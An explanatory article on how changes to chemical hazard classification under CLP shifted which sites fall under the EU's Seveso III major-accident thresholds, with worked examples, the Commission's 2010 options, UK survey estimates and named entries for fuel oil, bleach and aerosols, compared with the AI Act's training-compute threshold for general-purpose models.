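# Revising hazard thresholds when the classification behind them changes: Seveso III and the EU AI Act

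## What a threshold is built on, in chemical safety law and in AI law

Some safety laws apply only when a quantity reaches or exceeds a set number, called a threshold. The EU's major-accident rules apply to a company that stores a dangerous chemical in the European Union once its stock reaches a set number of tonnes. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on a company that trains an AI model once the training has used more than a set amount of computation. A law's coverage is the group of sites or models to which it applies at a given time.

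A five-tonne threshold has no legal effect until someone has decided which substances it covers and how to weigh them. Chemical thresholds depend on a system of hazard classification, and thresholds for AI models depend on a rule about which computations to count. Regulators revise both from time to time, and a revision can bring an unchanged site or model under the law or remove it from the law's scope.

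### Seveso III and its two tiers

The EU's law on major industrial accidents is informally named after Seveso, the Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The current version, Seveso III, is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), which replaced Seveso II (Directive 96/82/EC) on 1 June 2015. The directive applies to each "establishment", meaning the whole location under one operator's control, including its storage tanks, pipework and private railway sidings. It does not cover military sites, landfills, offshore oil and gas, or most mining and transport.

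Every operator covered by the law must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove this to the authorities at any time. The operator must also notify the authorities of the substances on site and their quantities, write a major-accident prevention policy, and review it at least every five years. Operators of upper-tier establishments, which hold larger quantities than lower-tier ones, must also produce a safety report that identifies possible accident scenarios and the measures against them, draw up an internal emergency plan, and give the authorities the information they need to plan for the area outside the site. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the authority runs an inspection programme based on a systematic appraisal of hazards.

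The EU had 11,059 Seveso establishments in 2022, about 43% of them upper-tier, according to the European Commission's *Implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). Germany had 34% of all establishments. Only some of the sites were chemical works, and the most common activities were power generation and supply (15%), fuel storage (11%) and wholesale and retail (9%). Many of the businesses near a threshold are therefore warehouses and depots, whose stock varies with trade.

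### How Annex I works

Annex I of the directive contains the thresholds. Its first part has 21 entries for categories of hazard, grouped as health, physical, environmental and other hazards, and its second part has 48 entries for named substances. Nearly every entry has two quantities in tonnes, one for each tier, usually written as a pair such as 50/200 tonnes. The table gives some of the pairs that the European Parliament and Council set.

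| Entry in Annex I | Type of entry | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute toxic, category 1 (entry H1) | Hazard category | 5 | 20 |
| Acute toxic, category 2, and category 3 by inhalation (entry H2) | Hazard category | 50 | 200 |
| Flammable gases, category 1 or 2 | Hazard category | 10 | 50 |
| Flammable liquids outside the stricter entries | Hazard category | 5,000 | 50,000 |
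| Phosgene | Named substance | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Acetylene | Named substance | 5 | 50 |
| Chlorine | Named substance | 10 | 25 |
| Methanol | Named substance | 500 | 5,000 |

Where a substance has its own named entry, that entry overrides the category. A site with seven tonnes of acetylene would fall outside the law under the flammable gas category, but acetylene's named entry puts the site in the lower tier.

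Annex I also has rules for counting. The relevant quantity is the largest amount that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time. The operator may ignore a substance held at 2% or less of its threshold, provided that it is stored where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. Where no single substance reaches its threshold, the operator must add up fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

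Each q is the quantity on site, and each Q is the threshold for that substance or category. Suppose a site has 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of other substances that fall under entry H2. Neither amount reaches its lower-tier threshold, but 6/10 plus 30/50 is 1.2, so the site is in the lower tier. The sum is only 0.39 against the upper-tier quantities. The operator does this calculation three times, once each for health, physical and environmental hazards, and a result of 1 or more in any of them puts the site in that tier. If a sum is already close to 1, reclassifying a minor item can raise it to 1 or more.

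### Where the categories come from

A note to Annex I refers the reader to Regulation 1272/2008 on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP) for the definition of "acute toxic, category 1". Seveso automatically follows the current version of CLP. The Commission updates CLP through acts called adaptations to technical progress (ATPs), and when one changes a substance's category, the change carries over into Seveso.

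CLP implements a United Nations scheme, the Globally Harmonized System (GHS). Before the GHS, countries had their own rules for classifying and labelling hazardous chemicals. According to *Background*, a guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a chemical could carry a "toxic" label in one country and none in another, which confused users and obstructed trade. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro and the 2002 Johannesburg summit recognised the problem, and the UN brought experts together to write common criteria. The GHS is not a treaty, so it takes effect only where a country or trading bloc legislates for it. The EU began with the European Commission's *Classification, labelling and packaging of substances and mixtures* (2007), the proposal that became CLP. According to the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, the regulation entered into force on 20 January 2009 and gradually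 replaced two older directives, 67/548/EEC on substances and 1999/45/EC on mixtures, until their repeal on 1 June 2015.

Seveso II had relied on those two directives in the same way. It used ten of their hazard categories, including "toxic" and "very toxic", so the repeal would have left it referring to a system that no longer existed. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2010) therefore ruled out doing nothing. It also ruled out swapping the old names for new ones, because the categories did not correspond one to one. For example, the cut-offs for lethal doses differed. Seveso III was adopted instead, and it took effect on the day the old system was repealed. It kept most of Seveso II's duties, and HSE's *Introduction to the Seveso III Directive* describes the regime as not fundamentally altered, though with stronger rules on inspections and public information. The larger question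 for an individual operator was whether the law still covered the site, and in which tier.

That question remained open after the switch in 2015. Another EU law, REACH, requires companies to register chemicals and supply data on their properties, and these data are used to classify chemicals under CLP. In 2010, the European Commission expected new data to lead to more classifications, which would automatically change Seveso's scope.

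### Training compute and the AI Act

The AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, partly by training compute, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train them. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the stricter class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it, and may argue then that the model is an exception. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's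 *AI Act* (2025).

Compute stands in for capability because providers can estimate it with reasonable ease, even before training starts. It also combines two things that matter, the size of the model and the amount of training data, in one figure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for many language models:

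C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens. Providers may instead calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the number of seconds they are used, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved.

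The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Providers also need only estimate it to within 30%, in their best judgement, so a provider could in good faith report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was 1.2 × 10^25.

### Four things a revision can change

The simplest revision changes the number. If the EU raised the lower-tier threshold for entry H1 from 5 to 10 tonnes, sites holding between those amounts would no longer be covered unless something else on site kept them in scope. The Commission made a similar change while drafting its guidelines on AI models, which use a second, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. It raised the threshold to that figure after a public consultation, having decided that several of its reference models were unrepresentative because academic groups and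 non-profits had trained them purely for research.

A revision can also leave the number alone and change the unit or the counting method. Seveso's threshold for dioxins and related compounds is one kilogram, with each compound weighted by its toxicity relative to the dioxin TCDD, using factors the World Health Organization set in 2005. New factors would change the quantity counted for the same drum of waste. Counting the compute used to train an AI model involves similar choices. If a provider generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a "parent" model, the Commission excludes the computation used to train the parent, but it says its list of exclusions may change. If that exclusion ended, a distilled model could pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold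 with no further training.

Which threshold applies also depends on the category to which an item belongs. Reclassification under CLP can move a substance from one toxicity category to another, and a different line of Seveso III's Annex I then applies. Similarly, under the AI Act, the Commission may designate an individual model as belonging to the systemic-risk class, even below 10^25 FLOP, if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models in that class.

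Finally, legislators can change the list of categories covered. CLP has four categories of acute toxicity, of which Annex I uses the first two and, mainly for inhalation, the third. Adding the fourth would bring in more sites, even if the tonnage and classification of their substances had not changed. The Commission's 10^23 FLOP test for AI covers models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to predict the weather would meet the test only if the Commission extended this list.

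### Coverage shock, net change and gross change

A hypothetical warehouse stores 30 tonnes of a liquid in acute toxicity category 2 and no other dangerous substance. Entry H2 applies, with lower- and upper-tier thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, so the warehouse is outside Seveso. The Commission then moves the liquid to category 1 because of new test data. Entry H1 now applies, with thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes, and the warehouse becomes an upper-tier establishment without ever having been in the lower tier. The stock, the building and the danger to the neighbours have not changed, but the authorities now know more about that danger, and the new status may well be justified.

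In a coverage shock like this one, sites or models enter a regime, leave it or change tier because the rule or classification changed, even though they themselves did not. Seveso III calls such sites "other establishments". A site that enters the law or changes tier because its operator altered the inventory is a "new establishment", and the operator must send the paperwork before making the change. A site that does so for any other reason gets time to adjust. The operator of the invented warehouse would have one year from the day the directive applies to the site to send the notification and draw up the prevention policy, and two years to submit the safety report.

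Suppose that six warehouses hold the liquid in similar amounts, and that the same update moves a second liquid from category 1 down to category 2. Five other warehouses each hold 15 tonnes of the second liquid, so they were in the lower tier under H1 and leave the law under H2. The net change, entries minus exits, is a gain of one site, and the gross change, entries plus exits, is eleven. An authority that looked only at its total number of sites would hardly notice the update, even though six operators would have to write a safety report and five would no longer have duties under the law. Neither figure includes sites that move between tiers, so tier changes need a separate count.

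The net and gross changes can differ as widely in practice. In 2010, the European Commission estimated that under one of the four ways of converting the old toxicity categories, 314 establishments would leave Seveso and 342 would enter. That would be a net increase of 28 establishments, or 0.3% of the total, and a gross change of 656.

Seveso and the AI Act are exposed to such shocks in different ways. Seveso sets its own tonnages but takes its categories from CLP, which serves labelling and trade as well as accident prevention. A decision about a chemical's label can therefore move a warehouse into the upper tier without any amendment to Seveso. The AI Act contains its own number, 10^25, which changes only if the Commission amends it by delegated act or legislators rewrite the article. The detailed counting method is easier to change because it is in the guidelines, which the Commission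 can amend or withdraw on its own. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

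## Translating acute toxicity from the old EU categories to CLP

Seveso II had two entries for poisons: "very toxic" substances, with thresholds of 5/20 tonnes, and "toxic" substances, with thresholds of 50/200 tonnes. These thresholds were the same whether the poison acted through the mouth, the skin or the lungs. A third, milder class, "harmful", had no entry. CLP assigns acute toxicity categories separately for each route of exposure, so one substance can be in category 2 if swallowed and category 3 if inhaled.

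A working group of national experts, industry and environmental organisations tried to match the old categories to the new ones. For flammable, explosive and water-polluting substances, it found CLP categories that covered nearly the same chemicals. The European Commission's 2010 impact assessment explained that the group did not settle on a match for "toxic" and "very toxic". The Commission then had to choose among several imperfect alignments.

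### Where the cut-offs fall

Both systems start from animal tests. Swallowing and skin contact are measured by the LD50, the dose per kilogram of body weight that kills half of the test animals. Inhalation is measured by the LC50, the concentration in air that kills half of them after four hours of exposure. A lower figure means a stronger poison. The table compares the cut-offs in the old directive, 67/548/EEC, with those in CLP.

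| Route and measure | Old: very toxic | Old: toxic | CLP category 1 | CLP category 2 | CLP category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral, LD50 (mg/kg) | up to 25 | 25–200 | up to 5 | 5–50 | 50–300 |
| Dermal (skin), LD50 (mg/kg) | up to 50 | 50–400 | up to 50 | 50–200 | 200–1,000 |
| Inhalation of vapour, LC50 (mg/l) | up to 0.5 | 0.5–2 | up to 0.5 | 0.5–2 | 2–10 |
| Inhalation of dust or mist, LC50 (mg/l) | up to 0.25 | 0.25–1 | up to 0.05 | 0.05–0.5 | 0.5–1 |
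| Inhalation of gas, LC50 | up to 0.5 mg/l | 0.5–2 mg/l | up to 100 ppm | 100–500 ppm | 500–2,500 ppm |

The old and new categories match only for vapours, where "very toxic" is the same as category 1 and "toxic" is the same as category 2. Category 3 covers vapours that the old system called harmful. For dusts and mists, the three CLP categories together cover the same range as the two old ones, but the limits within that range have changed. For oral toxicity, all the limits have changed. For dermal toxicity, category 1 is the same as "very toxic", but the old upper limit for "toxic", 400 mg/kg, now falls within category 3.

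Gases have a further complication, because CLP measures them in parts per million (ppm) and the old system used milligrams per litre. The conversion depends on the molecular weight of the gas, M. At 25°C it is:

ppm ≈ (mg/l) × 24,450 / M

For a gas with a molecular weight of 48, the old limit of 2 mg/l is about 1,020 ppm, well inside category 3. For a much lighter gas, the same 2 mg/l can exceed 2,500 ppm, the upper limit of category 3.

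### Two substances that change category

Suppose a site holds 8 tonnes of a substance with an oral LD50 of 15 mg/kg and no other substances that count towards the thresholds. The substance is no more toxic by any other route. Under the old system it was very toxic, so 8 tonnes put the site in the lower tier. Under CLP it is in category 2. If category 2 is given the 50/200 tonne thresholds of the old "toxic" entry, the site is no longer covered.

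A site with 30 tonnes of the same substance used to be in the upper tier, because the upper-tier threshold for very toxic substances was 20 tonnes. The substance is now in category 2, where the lower tier starts at 50 tonnes, so the site goes from the upper tier to being outside the law altogether. The same happens to any site with at least 20 but less than 50 tonnes. The European Commission noticed this gap but saw no real alternative, given that it wanted to keep the categories intact and stay close to the existing scope.

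The old EU system classified a substance with an oral LD50 of 100 mg/kg as toxic, so a site with 60 tonnes of it was in the lower tier. CLP puts the substance in oral category 3, which runs from 50 to 300 mg/kg. The old limit for "toxic" was 200 mg/kg, and because CLP has no boundary there, Seveso cannot reproduce the old limit by either covering category 3 or leaving it out. Covering it would add substances between 200 and 300 mg/kg that were previously classified only as harmful, while leaving it out would drop everything between 50 and 200 mg/kg, including this substance.

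Different thresholds could have reduced some of these effects. The Commission acknowledged that it could adapt the thresholds for the new categories, but it assumed for its analysis that the existing pairs of thresholds would carry over. No single threshold for oral category 2 could have treated every substance as before, because the category includes some substances whose threshold had been 5 tonnes and others whose threshold had been 50.

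### The Commission's options in 2010

The Commission discarded two options early on. Under option A, a technical committee would have screened toxic substances and listed by name those with real accident potential. The Commission thought this too complicated for companies and authorities. Option B would have taken only dusts and mists from category 3, which would have shrunk the law's scope too much.

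All four remaining options applied the 5/20 thresholds to category 1 and the 50/200 thresholds to category 2. They differed in which category 3 exposure routes would also fall under 50/200. The table gives the Commission's estimates of the effect on the EU's roughly 10,000 establishments, with the gross change added.

| Option | Category 3 routes covered | Exits, from "very toxic" | Exits, from "toxic" | Entries | Net change | Gross change |
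|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Oral; inhalation of dust, mist and gas | 314 | 10 | 131 | −193 | 455 |
| D | All | 314 | 0 | 342 | +28 | 656 |
| E | Inhalation, all forms | 314 | 101 | 10 | −405 | 425 |
| E* | Dermal; inhalation, all forms | 314 | 91 | 221 | −184 | 626 |

The same 314 sites exit under all four options, because each option ties "very toxic" to category 1, which is narrower than the old category for oral poisons and for dusts and mists. They are sites like the one with 8 tonnes in the example above.

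Most of the working group preferred option C. The old "toxic" band ends where category 2 ends for vapours and where category 3 ends for dusts and mists, so option C kept the old upper limit for both. But it would have been awkward to apply, because CLP uses a single hazard statement, H331, for category 3 by inhalation in any form, and a warehouse manager could not tell from the statement whether a product was covered. Option C also left out skin contact and vapours in category 3, both plausible ways for an accident to injure people.

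Option D had the simplest rule, which was to count every substance in categories 1 to 3, all of which carry the word "danger" and a skull and crossbones. It would also have covered substances for which only oral data exist. The Commission saw a safety benefit in that, because many substances that are toxic by mouth are also toxic by other routes. The drawback was that option D would have brought the largest number of new sites into scope.

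Options E and E* reflect what happens in an accident, where people are more likely to inhale a substance or get it on their skin than to swallow it. Both would have been harder to administer than D, because inhalation and skin data are missing for many substances and would have to be extrapolated. The Commission preferred E*. It estimated the net administrative cost at €2.4 million a year, compared with €2.5 million for C and €4.9 million for D. Option E would have saved €1.1 million a year, but the Commission rated it the worst of the four for protection.

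### From substances to sites

The site estimates are less precise than they look because the Commission did not have inventories of individual sites. It worked from 108 substances, 21 very toxic and 87 toxic, and counted how many fell in each range where the old and new cut-offs differ. It then assumed that 30% of establishments were covered because of health hazards. Very toxic substances accounted for 70% of that group and toxic substances for the other 30%.

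The dermal route illustrates the calculation. Of the 87 toxic substances, 21 (24%) fell in the range that dermal category 3 would add. Toxic substances were assumed to account for 30% of 30%, or 9%, of establishments, which is 900 of roughly 10,000 sites. Multiplying 900 by 21/87 gives about 217 new sites, close to the 211 in the impact assessment.

A share of substances may be a poor guide to a share of sites, because each substance counts once whether it is in hundreds of depots or a single factory. The 314 common exits were estimated from six very toxic substances. The Commission derived 105 of them from two oral poisons and 209 from four dusts or mists. It tested its results by doubling the number of substances, among other changes, and concluded that only a radical change in the assumptions would alter the overall result.

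Options D, E and E* all cover category 3 vapours, which the old law left out. The Commission had no data on which substances these were, so it counted none. It acknowledged that this understated the number of potential new sites, though an earlier study had suggested that few substances were involved.

The Commission also removed an adjustment that its consultants, COWI, had made for named substances. With the adjustment, COWI's estimates were −88 sites for option C and +133 for option D, each 105 higher than without it. The choice of named substances could therefore affect the number of sites as much as the choice of some exposure routes.

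### The UK survey

In 2010 HSE commissioned the research agency ORC International to survey every site under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, the British version of Seveso. About 1,100 sites received the questionnaire and 278 (25%) sent valid replies. These figures are from the British government's final impact assessment of October 2014, annexed to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (Northern Ireland)* (2015).

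One survey question covered the tonnage of substances that earlier research had marked as likely to change status, and another covered anything else on site that the old system classed as very toxic, toxic or harmful. The survey also requested each substance's safety data sheet, in which the supplier describes the chemical's hazards. Wilday, Fraser and colleagues used these replies in *Estimating possible impact of the Seveso III Directive for the UK* to work out how the new rules would affect each site.

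The researchers received about 1,650 data sheets on paper, and the quality was worse than they had expected. Few of the sheets for mixtures had enough information to classify the mixture definitively under CLP. After a toxicologist reviewed the substances that seemed likely to change status, more than half were removed from the list, largely because the data sheets had been poor. Only 188 sites had data good enough to support a conclusion.

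For each of those sites, the researchers compared the whole inventory with the old and new thresholds, including the sums of fractions that Annex I requires. They also considered whether flammable or environmentally hazardous stock would keep the site covered anyway. They scored each possible change of status as definite (1), probable (0.6) or possible (0.1), and scaled the total up to represent 940 sites. Each site in the sample stood for five, so one "possible" change added half a site to the estimate.

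New entrants were harder to estimate because sites outside the law had not received the questionnaire. The researchers counted the existing upper-tier sites that newly covered substances would have pushed into that tier if they had not already been in it, and assumed that the same number of outside sites would enter. The next table gives the results for the options under negotiation, including some that governments proposed after 2010.

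| Option | Category 3 routes covered | Entries | Exits | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 0 | 22.0 | −22.0 |
| E | Inhalation, all forms | 33.3 | 18.5 | +14.8 |
| E* | Dermal; inhalation, all forms | 43.6 | 18.5 | +25.1 |
| X | Dermal; inhalation of gas | 31.5 | 18.5 | +13.0 |
| Y | Oral; inhalation of gas | 10.3 | 10.0 | +0.3 |
| Y* | Inhalation of gas | 31.5 | 10.5 | +21.0 |

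Option Y has a third as many entries as Y*, which is hard to reconcile, since it covers everything Y* covers and the oral route as well. Under option E, a further 7.9 sites would move from the upper to the lower tier and 6.5 would move the other way. The decimal places in the results come from the scoring and scaling, and Wilday and colleagues warn that they are not physically realistic.

### Why the two estimates for option E differ in sign

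The European Commission expected option E to remove 405 sites across the EU, about 4% of the total. In the UK analysis, it added about 15 sites, or 1.6%. Part of the difference comes from new sites, which option E brings in only through category 3 vapours and gases. The Commission counted one gas, which accounted for ten sites, and no vapours. The UK researchers did look for vapours, and their survey found substances missing from the Commission's list.

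The estimates also differ on how many sites would leave the directive's scope. If the Commission's rates held for the UK's 940 sites, about 39 would leave and one would enter, but the UK analysis found only 18.5 exits. The Commission multiplied shares of substances by shares of sites. This method did not account for sites that store a reclassified poison alongside other dangerous substances, which often happens and can keep a site covered. The British impact assessment reprinted by the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment criticises the EU study on this ground.

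Neither difference alone reverses the sign of the net change. Combining the UK's 33 entries with the Commission's exit rate gives a net loss of about six sites, and combining the UK's exits with the Commission's entry rate gives a net loss of about 17.

The UK's net gain under option E is also uncertain. Wilday and colleagues made a second estimate of entries by listing the substances that option E would newly cover and asking an experienced process safety engineer how many sites outside the directive might hold enough of each to enter it. This gave 10 entries instead of 33, which would turn the net gain of 15 into a loss of eight or nine. For option E*, the two methods gave similar estimates of 50 and 44 entries. Option E would probably have had a small net effect in the UK, which could have been a gain or a loss, and the EU-wide loss was probably smaller than 405.

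### What Annex I finally said

The Commission's proposal followed option E*, but the directive that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2012 followed option E, with additions. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) copy the directive's hazard categories into British law. Entries H1 and H2 cover acute toxicity categories 1 and 2 by every exposure route, but category 3 only by inhalation. Entry H3, with thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, covers substances that seriously damage a specific organ after a single exposure, some of which the old system had classed as toxic or very toxic.

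Seveso III therefore does not cover dermal category 3. It does not cover oral category 3 either, with one exception. Under note 7 to Annex I, a substance in oral category 3 counts under H2 if neither an inhalation nor a dermal classification can be derived for it, for example because there are no conclusive data. This exception addresses one argument for option D, that oral results are sometimes the only evidence available.

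Under the note, the site with 60 tonnes of the substance with an oral LD50 of 100 mg/kg is no longer covered by the law if tests put the substance in category 4 by inhalation and by skin contact. If nobody has conclusive data for either route, the site stays in the lower tier. A new inhalation test with a mild result could later remove the site from the law's scope, even though the contents of its tanks would be the same.

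The change from E* to E suited the UK, whose negotiators had the survey results. The survey had identified the five substances with the most potential to bring new British sites under the directive, among them methyl acrylate and the pesticide dazomet. The final directive gave all five named entries with higher thresholds. Wilday and colleagues say the outcome had significantly less impact on the UK than the original proposal. The Commission had rated option E worst for protection, although note 7 and the named entries changed what that option covered.

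### The final UK forecast

Wilday and colleagues then repeated their calculation for the adopted text. Their low estimate left out substances that the toxicologist's review, or newly available EU classification data, had shown not to change status, while their high estimate included them. The October 2014 impact assessment, which covered only Great Britain, added the effect of other technical changes to Annex I, such as new rules for aerosols and bleach. The table compares the two forecasts.

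| Movement of sites | Toxicity and named entries, low | Toxicity and named entries, high | With other technical changes, low | With other technical changes, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the law | 1.5 | 25.5 | 5 | 17 |
| Leave the law | 15.4 | 21.5 | 24 | 30 |
| Upper to lower tier | 10.9 | 19.9 | 12 | 21 |
| Lower to upper tier | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Net change in sites covered | −13.9 | +4 | −18 | −13 |

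The range of −14 to +4 in the net change depends almost entirely on the entries. An estimate based on expert judgement gave 4.5 new sites in the low case and 10 in the high case, which makes the net change about −11 in both. The final impact assessment also lowered the high figure for entries, from 25 new sites to 13, because about half of the substances behind it had turned out not to change status. It then added the effect of the technical changes.

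The expert figure of 4.5 sites is the sum of estimates for seven substances, weighted by small probabilities. Most of the substances are chemical intermediates in the vapour band. For tert-butylamine, which is used in making rubber and pharmaceuticals, the analysts assumed a 10% probability that about five sites would come under the directive, so they counted half a site. They thought most sites holding it were already covered.

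Either way, the forecast was for a small net change made up of larger increases and decreases. A 2005 revision of the same list had been expected to bring in 158 British sites, an increase of about 14%.

The costs of sites entering scope and the savings from sites leaving do not simply cancel out, because a site that leaves has already paid the one-off cost of entering. The assessment reprinted by the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment put that cost at £15,000 to £23,000 for a lower-tier site and £100,000 to £135,000 for an upper-tier one, mostly for the safety report. A site that leaves saves only its annual costs, about £10,000 in the lower tier. Over ten years, the changes in scope were still expected to save British industry between £0.8 million and £2 million, because more sites would leave or move down a tier than would enter or move up.

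### Establishment counts before and after 2015

EU member states reported 11,297 Seveso establishments at the end of 2014, the last count before the new categories applied. They reported 11,776 in 2018, an increase of 4.2%. EU membership did not change between those dates. In 2010, the Commission had estimated that option E would reduce the number by 4.2%.

The European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) gives 11,059 establishments for 2022. The total appears to have fallen since 2018 because the UK left the EU. The 27 remaining countries had 10,836 in 2018, so their total rose by 223, or 2.1%. The report's text gives the increase as 168, which does not match its totals.

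| Year | Countries included | Establishments |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | EU of 28, including the UK | 11,297 |
| 2018 | EU of 28, including the UK | 11,776 |
| 2018 | The 27 without the UK | 10,836 |
| 2022 | The same 27 | 11,059 |

The forecast could still have had the right sign even though the number of sites rose after 2014. The Commission estimated the effect of one change with everything else held constant, and it left out category 3 vapours and the new named entries. The counts also reflect everything else that adds or removes sites, including companies opening and closing depots or changing their stocks, authorities finding sites that had failed to notify, and new classifications for individual substances such as nitric acid. Between 2018 and 2022 the total moved by more than 200 without any general change of categories, so ordinary movement could easily have hidden an effect of a few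 hundred sites in 2015.

The British figures allow only a slightly better test of the forecast. Great Britain had 947 sites in the summer of 2014, 596 in the lower tier and 351 in the upper. Subtracting one EU total for 2018 from the other gives 940 for the whole UK, including Northern Ireland, so the number in Great Britain had fallen by at least seven. That is compatible with the forecast of a net loss of 13 to 18, but a few closures would produce the same result.

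Totals also don't show gross change, and neither does the split between the tiers. The upper tier's share was about the same before and after 2018, but it would also stay the same if similar numbers of sites moved up and down. To measure the coverage shock, an authority would need to follow each site through June 2015 and record why its status changed. In 2010 the European Commission named the effect of the CLP alignment as the main thing to monitor, but its proposed indicators were the numbers of sites in each tier, their activities and main substances, and the exemptions granted.

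Even site-by-site records would miss some of the effect, because operators can respond to a threshold before they cross it. A company may find it cheaper to hold less stock than to comply with new duties. In the British consultation on the new regulations, one operator told HSE that it might manage its inventory to stay in the lower tier. If it did, the site's tier would be unchanged in the records, even though the new categories had altered how much it stored.

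## Fuel oil, bleach, aerosols and light gases: entries written to keep coverage steady

The choice of toxicity categories settled how Seveso III would treat poisons in general, but some individual products would still have entered or left the law's scope because of a new test result, a revised concentration limit or a change of unit. For these products, legislators wrote separate entries in Annex I or set new thresholds. A named entry overrides the hazard category, so a single entry can cancel the effect of a reclassification at every site that holds the substance.

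In its 2010 review, the European Commission looked at products affected by CLP and at substances on which industry or national authorities had raised concerns. It found no past accidents with specific substances that required changing the list. The table shows the outcome of the review for three kinds of product.

| Product | Thresholds with no special treatment (tonnes) | Thresholds adopted in 2012 (tonnes) |
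|---|---|---|
| Heavy fuel oil | 200/500 | 2,500/25,000 |
| Bleach with less than 5% active chlorine | 100/200 | 200/500 |
| Flammable aerosols containing flammable gas or a category 1 flammable liquid | No direct equivalent | 150/500 (net) |
| Other flammable aerosols | No direct equivalent | 5,000/50,000 (net) |

### Heavy fuel oil

Heavy fuel oil is the thick residue left from refining crude oil. In 2010 the Commission expected that it might be classified under CLP in chronic aquatic category 2, for substances that harm aquatic life over a long period. The thresholds for that category are 200 tonnes for the lower tier and 500 tonnes for the upper tier. A plant with 1,000 tonnes of fuel oil and no other dangerous substances would have gone from outside the law into the upper tier. The Commission could not estimate how many sites this would affect, but it thought they would include power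 plants and cement producers.

Annex I already had an entry for petroleum products covering petrol, kerosene and diesel, with thresholds of 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) added heavy fuel oil to it. At those thresholds, the plant with 1,000 tonnes stays outside the law, and the Commission expected the law to cover almost no new sites as a result. Parliament and the Council accepted the addition and extended the entry to alternative fuels that serve the same purposes and have similar flammability and environmental hazards.

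The new classification could also have brought sites under Seveso II before Seveso III took effect. The European Parliament and Council therefore used Article 30 of Seveso III to add "heavy fuel oils" to the petroleum heading in Seveso II. Wilday and colleagues date this change to February 2014, sixteen months before the rest of the new Annex I applied.

### Bleach

Household bleach is a weak solution of sodium hypochlorite in water. The old rules exempted mixtures below 25% from classification as toxic to the environment, and CLP ended that exemption. Ordinary bleach then fell under the strictest aquatic entry, with thresholds of 100/200 tonnes. According to an industry survey, this could bring about 200 or more sites under the directive, including warehouses and many small firms. The European Commission put the cost at about €3.8 million, or roughly €19,000 a site, and industry would bear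 nearly all of it.

For bleach, the Commission considered a named entry at 200/500 tonnes or an exemption for small packages (containers of up to 5 litres in boxes of up to 30 kilograms). It preferred neither, and its proposal had no entry for bleach. Following CLP was consistent with how Seveso already worked, and the Commission thought a later exemption could deal with bleach if necessary.

Parliament's environment committee disagreed, arguing in its report on the proposal (European Parliament, 2011) that the new concentration limit had changed the classification of mixtures without increasing the risk of major accidents. It cited the figure of 200 sites and a cost of €3 million to €4 million. One member, Elena Oana Antonescu, proposed thresholds of 200/500 tonnes in an amendment listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Elena Oana ANTONESCU related to 2010/0377(COD)*. The adopted entry has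 the same thresholds.

The entry covers only mixtures that contain less than 5% active chlorine, which excludes stronger industrial bleach. The mixture must also fall under no other hazard category in Annex I, and sodium hypochlorite must be the reason for its acute aquatic classification. A warehouse with 150 tonnes of qualifying bleach is outside the law instead of in the lower tier, and one with 250 tonnes is in the lower tier instead of the upper.

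The adopted text sets higher thresholds for weak mixtures that are classified as an acute aquatic hazard, whereas Wilday and colleagues say the change means these mixtures are not classified that way. They expected the change to keep household bleach out of scope in most cases, but a warehouse that stores enough of it is still covered.

### Flammable aerosols

Under Seveso II, a warehouse operator assessed spray cans by the properties and quantities of their flammable components. CLP introduced a category for flammable aerosols themselves, so there was no old threshold to copy. The new threshold would determine whether about 200 warehouses were covered.

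The working group that had matched the old categories to the new ones suggested thresholds of 150/500 tonnes for aerosol cans containing flammable gas and 5,000/50,000 tonnes for those without it. France checked these figures against its own sites and found that they would slightly reduce the number covered. The European Commission reported that 20 to 40 more sites across the EU might come under the directive, at an annual cost of about €0.5 million.

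Industry questioned whether the law needed to cover aerosols, given how manufacturers package them. EU rules on aerosol dispensers and pressure equipment already applied. One way to exclude aerosols was to raise the first pair of thresholds to 1,300/5,200 tonnes. A warehouse with 1,000 tonnes of these cans would then have been outside the law, but under the working group's figures it was in the upper tier. The higher thresholds would have removed nearly all of the 200 warehouses from the law's scope and saved the industry €3 million to €4 million a year. The Commission preferred the working group's figures because they kept coverage almost unchanged, and suggested that aerosols might qualify for a later exemption if someone showed that they posed no major-accident hazard.

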